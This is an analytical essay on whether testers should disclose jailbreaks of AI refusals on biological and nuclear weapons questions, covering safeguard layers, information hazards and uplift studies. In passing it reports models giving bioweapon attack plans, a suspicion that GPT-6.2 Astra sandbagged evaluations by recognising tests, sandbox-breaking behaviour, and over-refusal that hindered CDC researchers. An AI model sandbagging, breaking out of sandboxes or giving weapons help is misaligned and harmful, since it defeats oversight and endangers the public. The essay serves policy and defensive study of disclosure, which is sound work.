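# Why safety researchers withhold jailbreaks for biological and nuclear weapons refusals, and which disclosure norms apply

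## AI refusals on weapons questions and the people who test them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn from vast collections of text, some of which covers science that a weapon-maker could use. Their developers' rules forbid them to help anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request that those rules forbid. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its protections. Companies, governments and outside researchers try to find jailbreaks before people who would misuse them do, a practice called red teaming.

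Testers keep finding ways past AI refusals on weapons questions. A flaw that nobody reports stays unfixed, but describing it in public makes it available to people who want the weapon, perhaps before the developer has fixed it. Many testers therefore keep their jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics private, and some prefer not to look for them at all. How good a reason they have depends partly on what a refusal consists of and who is able to examine it.

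### The layers behind a refusal

Here, "safeguards" means everything that keeps a model from giving forbidden help. The innermost safeguard is training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on sample requests and preferred replies until it is likely to decline forbidden requests.

Refusals do not remove a model's knowledge. OpenAI demonstrated this unusually clearly in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for drug developers and biologists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, then the company's main model, with no further training. OpenAI changed the limit on what the model answers and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered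 63.3% correctly, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. Refusals earned no credit. OpenAI maintains that Rosalind still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that read what the user sends or what the model is about to send back, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, follows a written list of principles about which content is allowed. Anthropic (2025) built it specifically against jailbreaks that could draw out CBRN information. Users don't always see a refusal when a classifier blocks a request. When the classifiers on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for general use, stop a biology request, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking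 behavior* (2026).

In the outermost layer, developers watch for patterns of use, ban accounts, and check who a customer is before relaxing any restrictions. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025, and that OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Monitoring can pick up a pattern that no single message would reveal, but it can also come late. Experts who later read some of the ChatGPT conversations reportedly judged part of the information dangerously accurate.

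Developers stack these layers because they expect each of them to fail sometimes. In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tests models for developers, found such a failure in an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, where earlier test versions had refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards also refused every request, because the outer layer blocked it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that OpenAI, once told, supplied a new version that refused everything even with the classifiers off. The public would not have noticed the difference, but SecureBio argued for the fix because a jailbreak can defeat the classifiers and developers may disable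 them for approved customers. In either case, only the model's training would remain to make it refuse.

All of this assumes the developer runs the model on its own servers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it without the outer layers, and the developer cannot recall or patch every copy.

The burden of tight safeguards falls mostly on legitimate scientists. Anthropic's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, while OpenAI's executives, according to the Journal, were reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later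 it cut biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, the company counted about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. By its own assessment, the safeguards are as robust as before.

What counts as a jailbreak depends on which answers a model is meant to refuse, and that varies by date, model and user. An answer that took a trick to get in June might have been freely available in September. An approved laboratory that gets a frank reply from GPT-Rosalind-6 has not jailbroken it, but a member of the public who coaxed the same reply out of GPT-6 Astra might have jailbroken that model.

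### How dangerous the developers think their models are

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it defined the "High" level for biology and chemistry as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but it applied the label as a precaution and has kept it since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol on 17 November, rates both models High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI already rates both "Critical", the next level up, for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology as well.

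Anthropic uses two thresholds of its own, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and short of CB-2. In September it reached the same judgement, "with some uncertainty", about Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in their *System Card* (2026). Their November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, did not reach CB-2 either.

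High and CB-1 describe roughly the same risk, that an amateur gets real help causing a kind of harm that experts already know how to cause. Neither scale covers nuclear or radiological weapons, although the refusals do.

The reliability of the ratings is debatable, partly because they summarise tests that do not always agree. On GPT-6.2 Astra, one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found gains on some biology tests and losses on others. The same blogger suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is a guess, though OpenAI did report more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. For Anthropic's models, thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that CB-2 had not been reached, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have reached it. Refusals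 also make scores harder to interpret, since a model that declines a question may well be able to answer it. OpenAI therefore computes a second score that counts every refusal as correct. For GPT-Rosalind-6, that score was 85.0% on the biological-risk test, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicative of High.

The ratings describe what a model could do for someone the safeguards did not stop. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everybody, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Someone who thoroughly broke Fable's biology safeguards would get, without vetting, something close to what Anthropic reserves for approved laboratories.

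### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works on one forbidden question or a small cluster of them, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works reliably across many. In 2025, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability that "consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures across many topics", and its bounty programme that spring offered up to $25,000 for a verified one.

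Developers fear universal jailbreaks more than narrow ones because making a weapon takes more than one question. An amateur would need help at many stages, including with problems he could not have foreseen. With a narrow jailbreak, he gets past one obstacle and must then find a new trick for the next, and every failed attempt is another chance for monitoring to catch him. A universal jailbreak spares him that search and the failed attempts. It also lets someone who intends misuse but has no talent for jailbreaking use a method that somebody else worked out. The same method may work on more than one company's models, in which case a single repair is not enough.

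The line between universal and narrow jailbreaks is not always clear. If a technique unlocked nearly every forbidden question in biology but none in any other field, Anthropic would probably count it as universal, since the company has invited reports of universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, instead describe "more limited" jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains, and warn that these are dangerous too. Their example is an alleged narrow cybersecurity jailbreak that reportedly led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Whichever label a technique gets, its risk for weapons questions depends on whether it covers enough of the steps toward a weapon.

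Safeguards can still be broken, though some models resist better than others. Research by one of these two authors found universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it examined. Newer models are not always more resistant. OpenAI said of GPT-6.2 that it had adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Amy Chang, who heads research on AI threats at Cisco, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. If she is right, the practical aim is to make jailbreaks hard to find and to fix them quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND concludes that no single safeguard is enough and that protection must include measures outside the model, such as screening the purchase of precursors.

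### Who does the testing, and what they can see

A developer's own staff can see the most because they can run the model at any stage of training, with or without any safeguard layer, and compare their findings with records of what real users attempt.

Developers also bring in specialists to test their models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a "railfree" model, which had no biological safeguards in its training or filters. The experts were testing what the model would offer if every safeguard had failed, so they didn't need a jailbreak. They worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared details outside the testing group. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of the exercise.

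Government institutes get similar access. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, both tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. In a cybersecurity exercise, the institute used OpenAI models without the guardrails of the public versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the autumn of 2026, the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies whose models raise this concern could provide up to two-thirds of its funding.

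Non-profits such as SecureBio and FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, depend on what a developer agrees to show them and when. SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It had access to the model with classifiers off, railfree, and with full production safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an earlier OpenAI model, the company had also turned off the filters that block hazardous queries so that the testers could probe more deeply.

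Like customers, independent researchers mostly see only the released product with every safeguard running. Bounty programmes can give invited researchers more access. In 2025, Anthropic let participants in its programme attack classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly. Researchers who probe for harmful answers without an invitation are usually breaking the developer's usage policy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and may not feel safe admitting it.

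These differences in access affect what a result shows. SecureBio warns that its knowledge scores exclude refused questions, so they do not measure how much help a user would get with the production safeguards in place. An alarming answer from a railfree model is evidence of capability but does not show an attacker how to get that answer, whereas a jailbreak of the public product is evidence about the safeguards and also a working method for anyone who learns of it. Outsiders with the least access are therefore the most likely to find something an attacker could use the same day.

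### After a success

A tester who finds a jailbreak can keep it secret. This adds nothing to what attackers know, but it leaves the flaw open for the next person to find, who may misuse it. The obvious alternative is to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but they also describe a reporting system that makes it harder than it should be for companies to find out. The tester can also tell a government, which may be able to act when a company will not, as one reportedly did in the Fable 5 affair. Publishing the jailbreak alerts everyone, including users, rival developers whose models may share the flaw, and people who want to exploit it.

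Testers must also decide how much to disclose, and they may tell some audiences more than others. In a public notice, a tester can report only that a model's safeguards failed, or can also name the model and the field, describe the general type of method, or print the full prompts and replies. After the pandemic experts tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published their overall conclusion that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats. It withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights.

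## Which parts of a finding are dangerous to publish

OpenAI held back the pandemic experts' findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of risk, defining an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His definition doesn't cover false information, which matters here because chatbots often get things wrong. A recipe that doesn't work is not an information hazard in his sense, but a true report that a model provides working recipes may be one.

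Three of the information hazards Bostrom lists bear on jailbreaks. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be enough for a well-prepared person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so defenders who publicly discuss their worst vulnerability shorten the search.

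### Five parts of a finding

A full write-up of a jailbreak would contain the model's harmful answers, the technique that produced them, the tester's questions, the model's name, and the fact that the safeguards failed. Each part would give an attacker something different.

The harmful answers are the most obvious data hazard, because anyone who reads them gets the model's help without having to jailbreak anything. How useful they are depends on whether they are correct, which a novice may be unable to judge. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a Midwestern scientist who asked a Google research tool for a laboratory protocol and received 8,000 words. He judged the reply not entirely accurate but still a significant help to somebody with bad intentions. Publishing it with his corrections would have given readers something more useful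 than the original. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal. When a long answer contains errors, that piece could well be the knowledge of which lines are wrong.

A jailbreak technique can be dangerous even if it contains no biology or physics, because it lets an attacker ask the model questions the tester never thought of and get help when something goes wrong. An exact prompt is a data hazard, while a loose description of the method is an idea hazard, probably enough for a skilled jailbreaker but of little use to anyone else. A technique loses its value once the developer fixes the flaw, provided that the developer controls every copy of the model, whereas a harmful answer stays dangerous after the fix.

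The test questions can be dangerous to publish even without answers. An expert who writes questions about weapons draws on knowledge of where such projects tend to fail, and a novice often doesn't know what to ask. A good set of questions would tell him which problems to expect and which of them specialists take seriously, and he could then look for the answers in a library or ask another model.

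An attacker who knows which model is weak can skip trying one product after another and avoid the failed attempts that might get him noticed. In one case that Anthropic investigated, an intermediary platform automatically passed prompts that Claude had rejected to models with more permissive safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Publishing the name might help a less organised person more than an operator who has already automated the search. Customers and regulators also have good reasons to want the name, and researchers do publish comparisons. The New York Times cites a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

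The mere fact that a jailbreak succeeded can be dangerous to publish. Bostrom points out that showing something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can make others more likely to try it and succeed. A jailbreak reveals less, since it is common knowledge that persistent users get past safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* nevertheless reserves even the fact that some unnamed model is exploitable for trusted networks, not the public. The case for such caution grows as the fact becomes more specific. An attacker learns almost nothing from "a chatbot's safeguards failed", but might conclude from "a chatbot gave an expert a plan he found convincing" that the effort is worthwhile.

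### What David Relman left out

In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and biosecurity expert who has advised the US government, was testing a chatbot for an AI company before its release. One evening it produced a plan for a biological attack, including how to alter a well-known pathogen, where to release it and how to avoid getting caught. Relman said the chatbot was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk.

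When he described the evening to The New York Times, he asked the paper not to print the pathogen's name or certain other details because he worried that somebody might act on them. He also declined to name the chatbot, in this case because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* conflated the two reasons and reported that he had withheld both names for fear of inspiring someone.

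By leaving out the pathogen's name, Relman makes the chatbot's advice much harder to use or reconstruct. He also keeps the test questions from revealing what a leading specialist thought worth asking about. The pathogen is already well known (the paper calls it infamous), but naming it would tell readers that this organism, out of all the possible ones, had led to a plan that frightened an expert. The omission therefore guards against an attention hazard at least as much as a data hazard.

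Leaving out the company's name conceals which model is weak, which may have some security value. The company added safeguards after Relman's tests, but he thought them insufficient. If the product went on sale in that state, publishing the name would help attackers find it, but would also let customers and legislators press the company for something better. The confidentiality agreement applies regardless of this tradeoff. It would have bound Relman even if publishing the name were perfectly safe, and it spares the company embarrassment either way.

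The article does not mention a technique, and a model still in testing may not have required one. Relman chose to make public the fact of success, but he also revealed slightly more, because the article indicates in general terms what kind of change to the pathogen the chatbot proposed and what kind of place it picked out. Leaving out the data therefore did not remove the whole idea. Someone who took idea hazards very seriously would have cut those phrases as well, which would have made the warning vaguer and less persuasive.

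Other testers have named the models they tested, though they too withheld their most dangerous material. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the same newspaper transcripts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and let it name all three. He held back other conversations he considered too dangerous to share. In September 2026 the security-testing company Mindgard announced that it had jailbroken two Kimi models made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that they would then discuss biological weapons. Mindgard named the models but withheld the jailbreak's essential details, according to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Kimi is open-weight, so naming it pointed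 the public to a weak model that its developer cannot fully repair.

### The argument for withholding

Relman gave his reason for omitting the pathogen in a few words. Spelled out, it becomes an argument with five premises:

1. An attack with such a weapon could do very large and irreversible harm.
2. Some people want to carry one out.
3. The missing detail would help them.
4. Nobody can undo a publication.
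5. The public can have the benefits of the finding without that detail.

If all five premises hold, the tester should withhold the detail. They don't justify withholding the whole finding, because the fifth premise assumes that the rest is disclosed. The premises may also hold for one part of a finding but not another, so accepting the argument for withholding a model's answers doesn't by itself justify withholding the model's name.

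### How large the harm is, and who wants it

The record of biological attacks gives less reason for alarm than the argument does. The New York Times counts a few dozen since 1970, all fairly small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. Most experts consider a major catastrophe unlikely. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compares a virus to a fine Swiss watch and doubts that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together.

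Those who favour withholding reply that a small chance of an enormous loss still matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that printing a detail raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000. The expected toll is ten deaths, and few newspaper details are worth that. But this conclusion depends on the one in 100,000, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the expected toll falls to a hundredth of a death, and a benefit as ordinary as a quicker repair might outweigh it.

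The potential harm also differs from one weapon to another. Lewis and colleagues compare two discoveries that alarmed biologists. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice reported that a modified mouse virus killed even vaccinated animals. Because the virus is related to smallpox, the worst case was a smallpox that vaccines could not stop, which would threaten civilisation. In 2013, another group announced a new form of botulinum toxin. Toxins are hard to spread widely, so Lewis and colleagues consider the worst case to be a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe. They would require a stronger reason to publish the mouse-virus result than the toxin. By the same standard, a jailbreak that yields help with a contagious disease calls for more caution than one for a poison.

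There is stronger evidence that some people and states want to do this sort of harm. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician accused of preparing a poison for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, argues in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons.

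Suspicious use of a chatbot is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it looks. CBS News reports that the people in the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were working scientists, and that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm". CybersecAsia found it unclear whether the users behind similar prompts at other AI firms were malicious or merely testing the systems. Some of the apparent demand for dangerous answers may come from red teamers.

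The argument can still hold, because it requires only a few people with bad intentions. Their capability matters more than their number. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, since they already know it or will soon work it out. If the attackers are many and unskilled, publishing it can do more harm, because most of them might never discover it alone. A state weapons programme can employ its own jailbreakers and microbiologists, so the states on Weber's list do little to justify hiding a jailbreak. The case for secrecy rests mainly on the risk from people who have the motive but lack the skill.

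### Whether the detail would help

The best-known objection to withholding is that the information is already public. Scientific journals have published the protocols, open databases contain the genomes of several dangerous viruses, and sceptics told The New York Times that chatbots only present what is on the internet. The companies made a similar argument about many of the transcripts.

Public information can still be hard to find or to recognise as important. Lewis and colleagues therefore ask how much capacity for harm a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. A published protocol is one of thousands, some of them mistaken and most of them irrelevant to a weapon. A chatbot may select the right ones, put them in order and adapt them to the user's equipment, and that selection may not exist anywhere in public. Lewis and colleagues also observe that information can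 substitute for other resources, which makes it especially valuable to someone short of them. A working jailbreak can substitute for a knowledgeable colleague whom the attacker could never have recruited.

The objection only partly succeeds against withholding the harmful answers and the technique. Its strength there depends on how much the model adds to a search engine and a textbook, which researchers can test by experiment. The objection is stronger against withholding the model's name or the fact that the jailbreak worked, because neither contains a recipe and the case for hiding them rests on attention hazards.

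Much of the evidence here comes from two historical episodes. Lewis and colleagues recount that when governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan concluded that Western powers thought the weapons useful and went on to develop and use its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a more recent case, in which scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch and published their methods. The press then spelled out what the work implied, which in Esvelt's view efficiently spread true information that somebody might use to do harm.

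Nobody has counted the public warnings that inspired no one, so the two cases that support the theory are little evidence of how often a warning backfires. Both also involve governments that signalled for years what they feared, and a news story about one chatbot is a much weaker signal. Esvelt describes how information spread but doesn't show that anyone misused it. Bostrom gives no figures either, because he set out to catalogue hazards and expressly left aside how common or serious they are. The Frontier Model Forum expects its advice to change as research continues.

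Avoiding every attention hazard would also mean giving up almost all warnings. Relman's interview drew attention to biological attacks with chatbots, and so does every developer that announces strict safeguards for biology. Esvelt and other scientists told The New York Times that they worry about giving bad actors a road map, but they spoke to the paper anyway because they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

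Lewis and colleagues would answer that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. That is reasonable for a set of detailed answers, where the possible harm is large and few readers need the text. It is less convincing for the bare fact that a safeguard failed, because keeping that quiet also does harm, and the extent of that harm is uncertain too. Lewis and colleagues add that information clarifying the size of a hazard would be very valuable. At present, an attention hazard is a good reason to leave out a pathogen's name, which readers hardly need, but a poor reason to leave out the fact that a product is unsafe.

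### Whether publication can be undone

Doubt about whether to publish a detail favours waiting, because a tester can still publish it later but cannot take it back once it is public.

The danger from a published jailbreak seems less lasting than the danger from the answers it elicits. If the developer repairs the flaw, the technique stops working, even though its description stays online. A correct answer about a pathogen remains correct after any repair to the model. This is the main reason to treat the technique differently from the answers.

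The repair may also be incomplete, even for models that are not open-weight, because companies often leave older versions available. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to crops. When The New York Times asked it such questions, the model refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it offers the older models deliberately, because they are less likely to provide harmful information. Even so, a technique or question that no longer works on the newest model may still work on an older one that anyone can select.

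Waiting is also complicated because late attempts at secrecy tend to fail. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether somebody should have released a piece of information draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. It may even reward researchers who seek notoriety. Bostrom makes a similar point with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A tester therefore has to decide what to leave out before saying anything publicly. Announcing a sensational jailbreak and then refusing to show it also invites others to look for it.

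### What withholding costs

Critics of secrecy object most to the last premise, that the public can have the benefits without the dangerous detail. A company that receives a private warning may do nothing, and outsiders who never hear of the problem can't press for a solution. Insiders may also come to like the secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status in a culture of secrecy, so people with that access unsurprisingly see publication as a danger.

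The Kimi affair gives the critics some support. Mindgard notified Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and published its findings on 12 September. By Mindgard's account, which Adevărul reports, the company responded only after the BBC had asked it for comment. The BBC didn't need the jailbreak to do that. It only needed to know which product was involved and that its safeguards had failed, and Mindgard withheld the essential details throughout. One case can't settle the matter, but this one fits the premise rather well. The confidentiality agreement in Relman's case may have prevented similar pressure, because nobody could put the same question to an unnamed company.

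Sometimes the people who can fix a problem need the details, and a tester can share them with only those people. Researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA-synthesis companies' order-screening software no longer recognised them. Microsoft says it worked with those companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to distribute a patch, and delayed public disclosure until the protections were widely in use.

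Such an arrangement works only if it includes the right people, and a botulinum toxin reported in 2013 shows how it can go wrong. Its discoverers reported that no existing antitoxin neutralised it. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence that encodes it, so that nobody could use the data to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. But Lewis and colleagues point out that without the sequence, far fewer laboratories could work on a treatment. When other groups eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less novel than its discoverers had believed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

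A jailbreak finding is open to the same kind of error. Mint reports that Mindgard did not establish whether Kimi's answers about biological weapons would work, and nobody else can check them without seeing them. Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt one of Claude's answers for use against people, and Anthropic disagreed. Readers can't judge who is right without seeing the answer or an independent assessment of it. The New York Times addressed this by showing its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Showing an answer to seven experts is far less risky than publishing it, and they could still catch an error like the one about the toxin.

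## How much a published jailbreak would help an attacker

The seven experts could judge whether a chatbot's answer was realistic, but how much it would help an attacker also depends on what the attacker already has. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better someone can do a harmful task with a model, or with a published finding, than with what they already had. A clear explanation of a laboratory procedure gives no uplift to a person who owns an equally clear textbook.

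Researchers usually measure a model's uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The uplift from publishing a jailbreak has a different baseline, because an attacker without the jailbreak can also use open-weight models, weaker models with looser safeguards, and any jailbreak already in circulation. Publication helps him only to the extent that the newly jailbroken model is better than the best of these. Even when a model gives a great deal of uplift, a jailbreak of it can add hardly any if a comparable model already answers the same questions. If every comparable model has tight safeguards, publishing the jailbreak could give an attacker nearly all of the model's uplift.

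### The expected harm of publishing

The earlier estimate of expected deaths treated the chance of an attack as a single figure. For a published jailbreak, that chance has several parts:

added expected harm = (new holders of the method × share with intent × rise in chance of success × harm) − harm averted by a faster fix

New holders are people who learn the method from the publication and would not have had it otherwise. If the developer controls every copy of the model, this includes only people who can use the method before the developer fixes the flaw. The uplift from publication is the difference between their chance of success with the method and their chance without it.

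Every figure in this example is invented. Somebody posts a universal jailbreak, and 5,000 people are then able to use it. Five of them already knew it, so 4,995 learned it from the post. One in 10,000 of these wants to kill people with a biological weapon, so on average the post reaches about half a would-be attacker. The jailbreak raises such a person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, an increase of 2 in 10,000, and a successful attack kills a million people. Multiplying 4,995 by 1/10,000, by 2/10,000 and by 1,000,000 gives about 100 expected deaths. Such a post would cause no successful attack in roughly 9,999 cases out of 10,000, but the average is high because a million people die in the remaining case.

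| Change to the invented example | Expected deaths before the subtraction |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The jailbreak adds nothing to the chance of success | 0 |
| Only 1 in 100,000 new holders has intent | 10 |
| Success rises from 1 to 21 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A successful attack kills 1,000 people | 0.1 |

The result changes in proportion to each input, so errors multiply. If the share with intent, the rise in success and the death toll could each be ten times lower or higher, the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 100,000 expected deaths. A tester can't use a range that wide to decide whether to publish, but can see which figures would be worth knowing better.

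If the jailbreak gives no uplift, publishing it causes no expected harm, however many people read about it and whatever they intend. Fixing the flaw also prevents no harm, because nobody who found it would have gained anything. Publication might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as showing customers that a safeguard is weaker than they thought.

Prevented deaths can be subtracted only if publication gets the flaw fixed sooner than a private report would. Suppose that after a private report the flaw would stay open long enough for 1,000 more people to find it on their own, and that publication would get it fixed before they did. At the same invented rates, those people would have caused about 20 deaths, so publishing would still cause about 80 more deaths than it prevented.

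The formula also treats its inputs as independent, but they probably aren't. People who look for a jailbreak on weapons questions are more likely than the average reader to want a weapon or to be red teamers, and the most skilled among them would gain the least from a jailbreak. Experiments can do little to estimate the share of readers with intent, but they can measure uplift.

### What novices achieved with a model

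*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a working laboratory with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. In 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

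The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four participants with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

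Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a slight hindrance, but it makes the tripling assumed in the invented example unlikely. Using 1.42 instead lowers the example's expected deaths from 100 to about 21.

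That substitution is rough, since 1.42 applies to one task and making a weapon requires many. If the advantage multiplied over five tasks, it would be nearly sixfold. The trial's results show no sign of such compounding, because the estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32 in the same analysis.

The trial could also have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

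The study's other limits could bias its result in either direction. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so a practised user might get more help. But participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, set up a facility or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models.

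The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants were roughly in the position of someone whose jailbreak had already defeated them. The uplift measured in the trial is therefore the most that a published jailbreak for those models could have given a similar novice. A novice who could get the same answers another way would have gained less from it.

The gains were much larger on tasks done at a computer than at the laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and without. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or without. Accuracy rose from about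 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices using models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert results. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On many of the sets, the models did better alone than when novices used them.

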